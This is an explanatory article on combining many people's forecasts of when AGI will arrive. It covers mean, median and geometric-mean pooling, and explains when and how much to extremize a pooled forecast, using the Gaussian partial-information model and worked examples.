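# Partial-Information Models and Whether to Extremize Pooled AGI Forecasts

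## How AGI date forecasts are pooled, and what extremizing does to them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that could do most or all of the mental work people do. Definitions vary, and no theory gives the date when such a system will arrive, so people who plan around that date rely heavily on judgement. Online platforms, survey teams and small groups of practised forecasters collect judgements from many people and combine them into a pooled forecast, which is a single probability or a single distribution over dates.

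Extremizing moves a pooled probability further from a baseline, usually 50%, so that a pooled forecast of 70% might become 78%. The argument for doing this is that each forecaster lacks evidence that others hold, and so gives a cautious answer. The average of these answers is also cautious, even where the combined evidence would justify more confidence. How large the adjustment should be therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

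### Forecasts of a date

A single year, such as 2035, leaves out most of what a forecaster believes about when AGI will arrive. A cumulative distribution says more, because it gives the probability that AGI arrives by each date. The curve starts near zero, never falls, and levels off at the probability that AGI ever arrives, which can be well below 100%. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record on geopolitical questions, polled eight of its members in January 2023, and two of them named no year by which AGI would be 90% likely. Both put the chance of AGI ever arriving at 80% to 90%, because a catastrophe might come first.

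Anyone can read such a curve in either direction, from a date to a probability or from a probability to a date. On Metaculus, an online platform that pools the forecasts of its users, the curve for "the first general AI system" recently passed 25% in March 2028, 50% in November 2030 and 75% in October 2036. The 50% point is the median date, and the other two are the quartiles. (The word "median" also has a second use in this field, for the middle answer when several forecasters are lined up in order. Reports of AGI forecasts often leave the reader to work out which one is meant.)

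A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give probability p happen with frequency p. For example, it rains on 30% of the days to which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated forecaster may still know little, since someone who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated too. Measuring calibration takes many resolved questions, and the first AGI can arrive only once. The forecasting group Samotsvety points out that its track record comes mostly from questions that resolve within 12 months, so even a very good record doesn't show how well its members judge a date decades away.

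### Three averages

The eight Samotsvety members put the probability of AGI by 2030 at 20%, 23%, 26%, 28%, 33%, 35%, 39% and 40%. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities is 30.5%. The median, halfway between 28% and 33%, is also 30.5%.

The geometric mean of odds is calculated by first converting each probability to odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. Multiplying the eight odds together and taking the eighth root gives about 0.43, which converts back to a probability of 30%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer. Much of what follows uses these log odds, which are zero at 50%, −0.85 at 30% and +0.85 at 70%. Near 0% and 100%, small changes in probability produce large changes in log odds, so the step from 1% down to 0.1% is more than five times as long as the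 step from 50% to 60%.

The choice of average hardly matters for these eight forecasts because they are so close together. It matters more when forecasters disagree. For two forecasters at 10% and 70%, the mean is 40% and the geometric mean of odds is 34%. For two at 0.1% and 50%, the mean is 25% and the geometric mean of odds is 3%. The geometric mean's sensitivity to extreme forecasts is useful if the forecaster at 0.1% knows something the other does not. If that forecaster misplaced a decimal point, however, the error badly distorts the pooled forecast, which is a reason to discard the most extreme answers before averaging.

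### The extremizing formula

The simplest form of extremizing multiplies the log odds of the pool by a number d, the extremizing factor. If p is the pooled probability and q the new one,

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = d \times \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This amounts to raising the odds to the power d. A pooled forecast of 30% has odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. With d = 2, the odds become 0.43 squared, about 0.18, which is a probability of 16%. With d = 1.5, the probability is 22%.

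| Pooled probability | After d = 1.5 | After d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

A factor of 1 changes nothing. A factor below 1 pulls the pool back towards 50%, which is anti-extremizing.

Some models use the probit instead of log odds. The probit of p is the point on a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) below which a share p of the distribution lies. As with log odds, 50% corresponds to zero, while 30% corresponds to −0.52 and 70% to +0.52. Doubling the probit of 30% gives 15%, close to the 16% from doubling the log odds. The results differ much more for probabilities near 0% or 100%. Doubling turns a pooled forecast of 1% into roughly 1 in 10,000 on the log-odds scale and roughly 1 in 600,000 on the probit scale, so a factor estimated on one scale can't safely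 be used on the other.

Whether extremizing raises or lowers the probability of AGI depends on the date in the question. Applying d = 2 to the three points on the Metaculus curve lowers the 25% chance of general AI by March 2028 to 10%, raises the 75% chance by October 2036 to 90%, and leaves the median date at November 2030. Extremizing around 50% thus makes AGI look less likely in the near term and more likely in the long term, and it narrows the range of plausible dates. A reader who cares mostly about the next two or three years would see the risk fall by more than half, even though the median date stays the same.

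All of this assumes a baseline of 50%, which has no special standing. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, define extremizing as a systematic move away from the marginal mean, which for a yes-or-no event is its probability before anyone has looked at the particular evidence. They argue that a weighted average of forecasts needs extremizing because it does not behave like a forecast based on the forecasters' combined information. With a baseline of 10%, the same formula would move a pooled forecast of 30% up instead of down.

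### How the existing AGI pools work

The Metaculus curve for general AI comes from a question opened in August 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* About 1,900 people have forecast on it. Metaculus computes its headline figure, the Community Prediction, from each person's most recent forecast, giving newer ones more weight. Counting from the oldest, the nth forecast has a weight proportional to e raised to the square root of n.

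Those weights make the effective crowd much smaller than the stated one. If all 1,900 forecasts were still active, the newest 90 or so would carry about two-thirds of the total weight. Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. For this question, which closes in December 2199, that is about 18 years, so limiting the influence of old forecasts depends almost entirely on the recency weights.

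On yes-or-no questions the Community Prediction is a weighted median. On date questions the platform merges the individual curves into one weighted distribution. *Chimeric Forecasting*, a study of influenza hospitalizations, sets out the arithmetic for a related Metaculus ensemble. In *Chimeric Forecasting* (2024) the pooled density is a weighted sum of the individual densities,

$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \pi_j \, p_j(x)$$

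where p_j(x) is the density that person j assigns to the value x, and the weights π_j are non-negative and sum to 1. A density is the slope of the cumulative curve, so adding densities in this way is the same as taking a weighted mean of everyone's cumulative probabilities at each date. The weights in that ensemble depend on past performance, whereas the Community Prediction uses recency.

Neither the recency weights nor the median extremizes the forecast. Metaculus used to publish another pool, the "Metaculus Prediction," which weighted forecasters by their track records and then extremized the result. Metaculus said the extremizing compensated for systematic cognitive biases. It retired that version in November 2024, so the AGI dates that people now quote from the site are not extremized.

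Large surveys of AI researchers take a plain mean. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of researchers who had recently published AI papers, fitted a cumulative curve to each respondent's answers, and averaged the curves date by date without extremizing. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better or more cheaply than humans. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports a pooled 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. It also notes that the same researchers gave much later dates for automating all occupations, although an occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks. Extremizing would make both answers more confident without resolving this inconsistency.

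In 2022, Samotsvety used a more elaborate rule, dropping the highest and lowest forecasts for each question and taking the geometric mean of odds of the rest. Eleven members took part, and their probabilities for AGI within 20 years ranged from 10% to 70%. In January 2023, the group reported both the mean and the geometric mean of odds, which differed by about one percentage point for AGI by 2030. Samotsvety did not extremize its pooled forecasts in either exercise.

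The table gives the newest figures first, with the older ones for comparison.

| Pool | Date of forecasts | Combining rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | After mid-May 2026 | Recency-weighted distribution | 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030, 75% by October 2036 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | After mid-May 2026 | Recency-weighted distribution | 25% by September 2026, 50% by September 2027, 75% by November 2029 |
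| AI researchers, as reported by 80,000 Hours | 2023 | Mean of fitted curves | 25% in the early 2030s, 50% by 2047 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | Geometric mean of odds | 30% by 2030, 63% by 2050, 82% by 2100 |
| Samotsvety | 2022 | Geometric mean of odds without the highest and lowest forecast | 32% within 20 years, 73% by 2100 |
| 33 superforecasters, as reported by 80,000 Hours | 2022 | Median | 25% by 2048 |

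(Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting political events.)

These six rows do not all concern the same event, so comparing or pooling them mixes disagreement about the future with disagreement about what counts as AGI. The general AI question on Metaculus has four conditions, and 80,000 Hours considers it both too strict, because it requires robotic skills, and too lax, because it doesn't require long stretches of independent work. In 2022, Samotsvety forecast an economic transformation as deep as the one that cheap, full substitutes for human labour would bring. A year later, its members forecast a system that could pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try in good faith to unmask the machine.

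The Metaculus figure has also moved a great deal. In 2020 the median was 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. By the time 1,499 people had forecast, it was April 2030. At the end of October 2025 the median had moved back to June 2033, with an upper quartile of June 2045. The upper quartile in the newest reading is almost nine years earlier. Hundreds of people do not usually learn separate pieces of private information in the same few months, so swings of this size look more like a crowd reacting to the same news, though a change in who was forecasting could also produce them.

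Most of the Samotsvety members who forecast in 2022 had read, or at least skimmed, a long report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. The usual case for extremizing assumes that each forecaster has information the others lack. This shared reading may therefore weaken the case for extremizing the eleven forecasters' average of 32%.

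## Two reasons an average forecast can be too cautious

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two separate reasons why average forecasts are too cautious. The first is missing evidence, which is the usual argument for extremizing. Forecasters who have each seen only part of the evidence make moderate forecasts, so their average is moderate too. The second is random error. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so a forecaster whose evidence justifies 97% has much more room to err downwards than upwards, and the mean of many such forecasts falls below 97%.

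Extremizing can correct for both missing evidence and random error, so the two are easy to confuse. But overlap in what forecasters have read weakens only the missing-evidence argument for extremizing. Using a different kind of average corrects for most of the random error.

### Missing evidence

Satopää gives a medical example in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*. Two calibrated doctors each put a patient's chance of good health at 90%, one after looking only at an MRI scan and the other after looking only at a blood test. Neither has made a mistake. Anyone who saw both results would go above 90%, yet the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 90%.

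The two numbers alone don't determine how far above 90% the pool should go. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show this with coins. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two observers each see a flip of it land heads. Before the flip, the odds that the coin is two-headed are 1 to 1. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin lands heads half the time, so seeing heads doubles the odds to 2 to 1. Each observer therefore correctly reports a 2/3 probability that the coin is two-headed.

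If both observers watched the same flip, they have one piece of evidence between them and the right pooled forecast is 2/3. If they watched different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, so the odds double twice, to 4 to 1, and the right pooled forecast is 4/5. The correct extremizing factor is 1 for the same flip and 2 for different flips. If ten observers each watched a different flip and every flip landed heads, the odds would reach 1,024 to 1, although each observer would still forecast 2/3.

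Nobody can tell from the two reports which case holds. A long series of draws would help, but the arrival of AGI is only one draw. Over a series, the observers would disagree roughly a quarter of the time if they saw different flips, and never if they saw the same one.

Even a long record of forecasts isn't always enough to show how to pool them without the outcomes. In another of the paper's examples, there are four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D. One forecaster learns only whether the situation is in the pair A and B, and the other learns only whether it is in the pair A and C. If the event has a 100% chance in A, 20% in B, 20% in C and 60% in D, each forecaster says 60% when the situation is in their pair and 40% when it isn't. If the chances are instead 40%, 80%, 80% and 0%, the forecasters give the same reports equally often and are still calibrated. But when both say 60%,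 which happens only in A, the right pooled forecast is 100% in the first setup and 40% in the second.

The 40% answer requires evidence that points one way when each piece is taken separately and the other way when the pieces are combined, like two drugs that each help alone but do harm together. That may be rare. Satopää and colleagues still conclude that every pooling rule needs an assumption about how the forecasters' evidence overlaps. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) makes the more general point that one pattern of calibrated forecasts can fit many different correct pooled answers.

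### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated

The overlap affects the size of the correction but not its average direction. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if it gives weight to at least two forecasts that sometimes differ. The average is underconfident, meaning it stays too close to the event's overall frequency.

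*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* illustrates the problem with two calibrated experts who forecast every day over a period that divides into three equal parts.

| Part of the period | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Middle | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The last column follows from calibration alone. Expert 1 says 2/3 only in the last part, so the event must happen on two-thirds of those days. The same reasoning applies to Expert 2 in the first part. Expert 1 says 1/3 throughout the first two parts, so the event must happen on one-third of those days overall, which is possible only if it never happens in the middle part. The event's overall frequency is 4/9, and the average forecast is too close to 4/9 in every row.

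The general proof takes only a few lines. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, let X₁ and X₂ be two calibrated forecasts, and let M be their average. Write E for the expected value, the long-run average over many questions. If a forecast X is calibrated, Y averages x on the occasions when the forecast is x, so E[YX] = E[X²]. It follows that

$$E[YM] = \tfrac{1}{2}E[X_1^2] + \tfrac{1}{2}E[X_2^2] = E[M^2] + \tfrac{1}{4}E[(X_1 - X_2)^2]$$

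The first step uses calibration and the second is algebra. If M were calibrated too, E[YM] would equal E[M²] and the last term would be zero. But that term is positive if the two forecasts sometimes differ, so in that case M cannot be calibrated.

The same term shows why the error is underconfidence. The straight line that best predicts the outcome from M has the slope

$$1 + \frac{E[(X_1 - X_2)^2]}{4\,\mathrm{Var}(M)}$$

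where Var(M) is the variance of the average, a measure of how much it moves from one question to the next. The slope is greater than 1, so when M moves away from the overall frequency, the chance of the event tends to move further. For the two experts in the table the slope is 4: the average rises by 1/6 between the middle and last parts while the true frequency rises by 2/3.

Satopää and Ungar extend the result from probabilities to forecasts of any numerical quantity. AGI date forecasts are usually whole probability distributions, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Hora with a 2004 proof for that case. Changing the type of average doesn't solve the problem. Satopää proves that, if forecasters hold finite amounts of information, a pool cannot make full use of that information if it always falls strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when they differ. Satopää's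 proof applies to the geometric mean of odds and, in all but contrived cases, the median.

### What shared evidence changes

Satopää uses a simple model to argue that averaging gives private evidence too little weight, rather than counting shared evidence too many times, as researchers have sometimes claimed. In the model, two experts predict a quantity whose baseline value is zero. Each expert's prediction is the sum of a shared part S and a private part, P₁ or P₂, and the parts are independent. The full evidence justifies a prediction of S + P₁ + P₂. The average is S + P₁/2 + P₂/2, which gives the shared evidence the right weight and the private evidence half the weight it should have. With a hundred such experts, each private part would get a hundredth of its proper weight.

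An average therefore loses little when forecasters share most of their evidence. In Satopää's example, 787 people at a country fair in 1906 looked at the same ox and guessed its weight. Their mean guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

Satopää and Ungar found the same pattern when they pooled the predictions of statistical models. For two models with entirely different input variables, the best extremizing correction multiplied the pool's distance from the baseline by 1.70 and cut the plain average's mean squared error by 14%. For two models whose inputs largely overlapped, the best multiplier was 1.44 and the error fell by only 4%.

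### Random error near 0% and 100%

Random error can make an average too cautious even if everyone has the same evidence. Suppose three people read the same report, which justifies a forecast of 95%. One reads it correctly and says 95%. Another overrates the evidence by 2 units of log odds and says 99.3%, and the third underrates it by the same amount and says 72%. Their mean is only 89%, because the upward error adds 4 percentage points and the downward error removes 23. An extremizing factor of about 1.4 would bring the mean back to 95%.

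The same errors around 50% would give forecasts of 12%, 50% and 88%, and the mean would be exactly right. The distortion is therefore largest, relative to the probability of the less likely outcome, when an event is very likely or very unlikely. For AGI, this matters most at the nearest dates, where a few careless answers of 20% can noticeably raise the mean when most forecasters say 1% or 2%.

For the three readers, both the median and the mean of the log odds are 95%. Baron and colleagues write that the median avoids this distortion and that the mean of the log odds "arguably" does. The qualification makes sense because the mean of the log odds avoids it only if errors above and below the right answer balance in size, which a single extreme mistake can prevent. For the median, it is enough that errors fall above and below the right answer equally often.

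*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system built from language models, compares the median and mean of human forecasts on 498 questions. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (lower is better). For members of the public, with about 49 answers per question, the median scored 0.1450 and the mean 0.1586. For superforecasters, with about eight answers per question, the scores were 0.1110 and 0.1123. Using the median instead of the mean therefore lowered the score by 9% for the public and 1% for superforecasters. The larger gap for the public is consistent with their answers containing more random error, though a minority of badly informed people could also produce it.

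Taking the median does not correct for missing evidence, since the median of the two doctors' forecasts is still 90%. A median may therefore need correcting only for missing evidence, while a mean may need correcting for both causes. Baron and colleagues suggest that this difference can, in principle, help to separate the two.

The mean and median of Samotsvety's January 2023 forecasts of AGI by 2030 were identical, so there is no sign that random error distorted the mean. At around 30%, even large errors would move the mean only a few points. The case for extremizing that pool therefore depends almost entirely on individual forecasters lacking some of the evidence. Plain averages of many people's probability curves, such as the one from the survey of AI researchers, are more exposed to random error, especially in their tails.

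### Overconfident and underconfident forecasters

Averaging the forecasts of a large group cancels some of the random error, but not a bias that most forecasters share. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) therefore separates bias from information and noise when analysing how pooling methods work.

Some forecasts are biased towards 50%, and extremizing helps correct this even if there is only one forecaster. *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* (Peker and Wilkening, 2022) cites strong evidence that people overestimate the chance of rare events and underestimate the chance of very likely ones. *AIA Forecaster* reports that language models often hedge towards 50% too, for example by answering 60% when the right answer is 85%.

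Overconfidence has the opposite effect. Suppose the two coin observers overrate what they saw and double their log odds, so each reports 4/5 instead of 2/3 after seeing heads. The table shows the extremizing factor that would give the right pooled forecast.

| What the observers saw | Right pooled forecast | Factor if each says 2/3 (calibrated) | Factor if each says 4/5 (overconfident) |
|---|---|---|---|
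| The same flip | 2/3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Different flips | 4/5 | 2 | 1 |

When overconfident observers have seen different flips, their pooled forecast needs no correction, because their exaggeration happens to make up for the evidence each of them lacks. If they saw the same flip, the pooled forecast needs anti-extremizing, which moves it toward 50%. Extremizing by a factor of 2 would instead move it from 80% to 94%, when the right answer is 67%.

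*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* describes the same tension for averages of whole distributions. These averages tend towards underconfidence as the forecasters become more diverse, but remain overconfident when the forecasters are individually overconfident and not very diverse. The paper recommends dropping the highest and lowest forecasts from an underconfident pool, which narrows the pooled distribution, and dropping the moderate forecasts from an overconfident one, which widens it. If AGI forecasters have read the same essays and trust them too much, their average would be overconfident, and extremizing it would make it worse.

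Using the median to avoid random error can make overconfidence more of a problem. Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues studied pools of overconfident forecasts that were fitted too closely to past data. The mean pool's prediction intervals were too wide, so they contained the true value too often, while the median pool's were too narrow. Disagreement between forecasters widens a mean pool and can hide their individual overconfidence. The median partly removes this protection.

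## How overlap sets the amount of extremizing: the Gaussian partial-information model

The coin example covers only the two extremes, in which observers share all of their evidence or none of it. Most forecasters share some of their evidence. Satopää and colleagues built the Gaussian partial-information model, which uses the Gaussian (or normal) distribution to give the extremizing factor for intermediate amounts of overlap.

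### The pool of evidence

The model treats all the evidence about an event as many small pieces. Each piece counts either for or against the event, and the event happens if the pieces add up to more than zero. Before anyone sees any evidence, the total is as likely to be positive as negative, so the event has a 50% chance. Because the pieces are small, numerous and independent, their total follows a normal distribution. Its variance can be set to 1 because the units are arbitrary.

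Each forecaster sees some of the pieces and knows what they add up to. Two numbers describe a group of such forecasters:

- The information share, δ, is the fraction of the whole pool that one forecaster used.
- The overlap, λ, is the fraction of one forecaster's evidence that another forecaster also used.

In the simplest version, δ is the same for every forecaster and λ is the same for every pair. Without this simplification, the model would need 210 parameters for a group of 20 forecasters instead of two, far too many to estimate from one forecast per person.

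Both numbers refer only to evidence that forecasters used, which may be less than they had access to. Satopää and colleagues mention a forecaster who predicts elections from economic indicators alone. Even if that person has seen every opinion poll, the polls are not part of their share. Likewise, two people who read the same report can have an overlap below 1 if they base their forecasts on different parts of it.

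Suppose the pieces that a forecaster saw add up to x. The unseen pieces have an average total of zero and a variance of 1 − δ, and the event happens if they add up to more than −x. The forecaster's probability is therefore

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. In other words, the probit of the forecast is x/√(1 − δ), so anyone who knows δ can work backwards from the forecast to x.

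A forecaster with no evidence always answers 50%, and one with all the evidence always answers 0% or 100%. A forecaster with half the evidence is equally likely to give any probability. One with 4% of the evidence gives forecasts between 42% and 58% on about two-thirds of questions.

### The ideal forecast and the recoverable forecast

The ideal forecast, which Satopää and colleagues call "oracular", uses all the evidence that anyone in the group used. Someone who pools forecasts sees only the probabilities, and the best forecast they can make from these is the "revealed" forecast, called the recoverable forecast here. Both are calibrated, but the ideal forecast usually draws on more evidence.

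Suppose two forecasters share some evidence and each also has some private evidence. Their forecasts imply that each saw evidence adding up to +3. The group's total is 3 if all of that evidence was shared and 6 if all of it was private, but the two forecasts are the same in both cases. With an overlap of 0.5, the best estimate of the total is 4.

### Deriving the extremizing factor

The same reasoning works for N forecasters. Let x₁ to x_N be the sums they saw, and let T be the total of the whole pool. Nothing distinguishes one forecaster from another, so the best estimate of T is some constant c times the sum of all the x's. The constant is the slope of the line that best predicts T from that sum, which is their covariance divided by the variance of the sum:

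$$c = \frac{N\delta}{N\delta + N(N-1)\lambda\delta} = \frac{1}{(N-1)\lambda + 1}$$

The top line is Nδ because each x is itself a part of T and has variance δ. The second term in the bottom line comes from the overlap between pairs of forecasters. Multiplying c by N gives the number by which to multiply the average x:

$$\gamma = \frac{N}{(N-1)\lambda + 1}$$

This estimate accounts for a fraction γδ of the variance of T, leaving 1 − γδ unexplained. The recoverable forecast is therefore Φ(γx̄/√(1 − γδ)), where x̄ is the average x. Since x̄ is √(1 − δ) times the average probit,

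$$\text{probit of the recoverable forecast} = \frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\delta}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma\delta}} \times \text{average probit}$$

The fraction is the extremizing factor. It applies on the probit scale, to the average of the forecasters' probits.

The factor combines two corrections. Multiplying by γ corrects for how averaging dilutes private evidence. The square roots make a further, usually smaller, correction because the group's combined forecast leaves less uncertainty than any single forecast. With no overlap, γ equals N, so the formula adds up the evidence instead of averaging it. Satopää and colleagues compare this to a vote weighted by the strength of each forecaster's evidence. As overlap increases, the best rule changes smoothly from voting to averaging.

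### Twenty forecasters who each know 4%

The table applies the formula to 20 forecasters with δ = 0.04 whose average probit corresponds to 30%. It assumes that the evidence consists of a common core that everyone used and a separate private part for each forecaster.

| Overlap (λ) | Extremizing factor | A pooled 30% becomes | Share of the pool the group used | Share recoverable from the forecasts |
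|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 1% | 65% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 15% | 42% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 26% | 19% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 29% | 8% | 4% |

If any two forecasters share a fifth of their evidence, the event becomes a remote possibility, but if they share 95%, the pooled forecast barely changes. For a pooled forecast of 70%, the results are mirrored, at 99%, 85%, 74% and 71%.

The last column, γδ, is the share of the evidence a single forecaster would need to do as well as the recoverable forecast. With an overlap of 0.95, the 20 forecasts together are little more informative than one of them.

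The information share matters much less than the overlap here. The layout sets an upper limit on δ, because the common core and all the private parts have to fit into the pool. The core takes up λδ, and each of the N private parts takes up (1 − λ)δ, so

$$\delta\,\bigl(\lambda + N(1-\lambda)\bigr) \le 1$$

Raising δ from 0.04 to the highest value that fits changes the four factors only to 4.7, 2.0, 1.27 and 1.08.

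This limit applies only to the layout with a common core, though Satopää and colleagues present it as general. Suppose three forecasters each see a different two-thirds of the pool, so that exactly two of them see each piece. The inequality rules out their overlap of 0.5, even though this arrangement is possible. The layout affects the group's total share of the evidence but not the formula for the factor.

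The recommendation in the first row of the table is unrealistic. Forecasters who each know 4% of the evidence seldom give forecasts far from 50%, and their average is even closer to 50% if their evidence is mostly separate. With an overlap of 0.2, the average would be at least 20 percentage points from 50% on only about one in six million questions, compared with about one in 2,500 with an overlap of 0.5 and one in 120 with an overlap of 0.95. A real pooled forecast of 30% would therefore be a sign that the forecasters know more than 4% of the evidence, share more than a fifth of their evidence, or did not start from 50%.

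### Large crowds

Crowd size matters less than one might expect. Dividing the top and bottom of γ by N shows what happens as the crowd grows:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)/N} \;\to\; \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

If δ is small compared with λ, the square roots nearly cancel and the factor is close to 1/λ. With a common core, δ has to be small in a large crowd. For example, if 1,000 forecasters have an overlap of 0.5, each can have used at most 0.2% of the pool.

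With an overlap of 0.5 and a small δ, the factor is about 1.33 for two forecasters, 1.78 for eight and 1.90 for 20, and it never gets much above 2. Most of the increase comes from the first few forecasters, so a platform with 1,900 needs only slightly more extremizing than a panel of 20 with the same overlap.

The limit also shows that multiplying a large crowd's probit by 1.5 amounts to assuming that any two members share two-thirds of their evidence. A factor of 2 implies that they share half, and a factor of 1.1 implies about 90%.

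### Shared evidence gets too much weight

Extremizing an average raises the weights on shared and private evidence by the same factor. For the 20 forecasters with an overlap of 0.5, a plain average gives the shared evidence its proper weight of 1, but gives each forecaster's private evidence a weight of only 0.05 when it should also be 1. Multiplying by γ raises these weights to 1.9 and 0.095.

So the core now counts for almost twice as much as it should, while the private information still counts for less than a tenth of what it should. Extremizing this much is still the best use of the forecasts alone, because nobody can tell from them which part of the average came from the core. If the core is a widely read but misleading essay, extremizing increases the resulting error.

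The recoverable forecast can therefore be far from the ideal one. Satopää and colleagues prove that the ideal forecast is more likely than not to be more extreme than the average probit, unless everyone used the same evidence, but the probability may be only modestly above 50%. For the 20 forecasters with an overlap of 0.5, the ideal forecast is more extreme than the average on 59% of questions. On 36% it falls on the other side of 50%, because the private evidence, fully counted, outweighs what the average suggested. On the remaining 5% it lies between 50% and the average.

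Asking one expert to predict another expert's answer can sometimes recover the missing information. In *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) consider experts who each see one common signal and one private signal, and who predict the sum of all the signals. The signals are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. An expert knows the common signal but nothing about another expert's private signal, so the best prediction of the other's answer is the common signal itself. Subtracting it from each expert's answer leaves the private signals, and adding these to the common signal gives the exact total.

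With 20 experts in this set-up, the overlap is 0.5 and the ordinary answers recover only 18% of the variance. The extra question raises that to 100%. Frongillo and colleagues prove that when the overlaps follow a more complicated pattern, one suitably chosen question per expert is always enough.

Some of these questions are very hard to answer, however, because they ask what one expert expects another to expect of a third. Even the simple version works only if the expert knows which evidence the other has seen. Forecasters who have worked together might know this, but strangers on a forecasting platform would mostly be guessing.

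### When the overlap is unknown

Not knowing the overlap is no reason to use a plain average. In *Bayesian aggregation of two forecasts in the partial information framework*, Ernst, Pemantle and colleagues analyze two forecasters who each used half the pool of information and whose overlap could be anything from 0 to 1. They start by treating every overlap as equally likely, then give more weight to those that better fit the two forecasts. They compare five ways of pooling forecasts of 60% and 80%.

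| Method | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 70.0% |
| Average of the probits | 70.8% |
| Model with an overlap of 0.5 | 81.4% |
| Model with an unknown overlap | 83.3% |
| Sum of the log odds, which assumes no shared evidence | 85.7% |

The forecast is higher with an unknown overlap than with an overlap of 0.5, because a low overlap would justify much more confidence, while even complete overlap would only lower the pooled forecast to the average. Ernst and colleagues say that almost anyone who pools forecasts for a living would choose a number between 70% and 86%. They regard the choice within that range as a practical matter that mathematics can't settle.

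Their example involves two very well-informed people, so it is weak evidence about a large crowd whose members know much less. It also starts from the assumption that 10% overlap is no less plausible than 90%, which would be strange for forecasters known to have read the same reports.

### Does shared evidence ever mean no extremizing?

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning*, a plain-language article about the model, Satopää advises readers to "not extremize at all" if all the experts have exactly the same information. The model gives a factor of exactly 1 in that case. But in the model, forecasters with identical evidence also make identical forecasts, so averaging them changes nothing. If any two forecasts differ, the overlap must be below 1, and the symmetric formula gives a factor above 1.

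The difference between "not at all" and "hardly at all" may be too small to matter. With 20 forecasters and an overlap of 0.95, extremizing lowers a pooled forecast of 30% by only one percentage point. The phrase is a bigger problem when people apply it to forecasters who had access to the same evidence but disagree.

Satopää's example of a crowd that needs no extremizing is the one guessing an ox's weight at a country fair, where everyone could look at the same ox. But their guesses differed, so under the model they could not all have used the same information.

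*Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) treats a very similar case the opposite way. It analyses the guesses of 416 students who estimated the weights of 20 people from photographs. Every student saw the same pictures, but the paper attributes the differences between their guesses to different information, because each student may have used different parts of a picture. By that reasoning, the people at the fair also had different information, and their average should have needed some extremizing. So equal access to evidence does not establish that λ is 1.

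The Gaussian partial-information model can't give a factor of 1 when forecasts differ, but the measurement-error model can. It assumes that forecasts differ only through random error, as with the three readers of one report, so a suitable average needs no extremizing.

Satopää and colleagues find this model implausible because it describes people who apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small mistakes. Their objection is convincing for a large, varied crowd forecasting political events, but weaker for people who start from the same few reports and differ mainly in how they turn an impression into a number.

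### Unequal forecasters

The rule that any disagreement calls for extremizing also depends on the forecasters being equally well informed. If Ann has read one report and Ben has read that report and a second one, Ben's evidence includes all of Ann's, so the best pooled forecast is Ben's.

If Ann says 70% and Ben says 60%, averaging their probits gives 65%. The right answer is 60%, so the correct factor is about 0.65, which is anti-extremizing. If Ann says 60% and Ben says 70%, the right answer is 70%, so the correct factor is about 1.35. Extremizing is still the better choice over many questions, but it makes some forecasts worse.

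Satopää and colleagues expect the need for extremizing to increase with the number of forecasters, their expertise and their diversity, and to decrease when they collaborate or share resources. The effect of expertise is the least straightforward of these. The researchers also suggest that the average forecasts of superforecaster teams need little extremizing because the members know a great deal and share it.

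In the formula, sharing more information lowers the extremizing factor, while knowing more raises it. For two forecasters with an overlap of 0.9, raising δ from 10% to 90% increases the factor from 1.06 to 1.45. But experts who know that much will usually be close to 0% or 100% already, so even the larger factor would move their pooled forecast by only a few percentage points, for example from 97% to 99.7%.

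### What the model assumes

The formula depends on several assumptions, and some of them fit AGI forecasts poorly.

Every forecaster is calibrated. The formula takes exaggerated forecasts at face value, so it pushes an overconfident pool too far.

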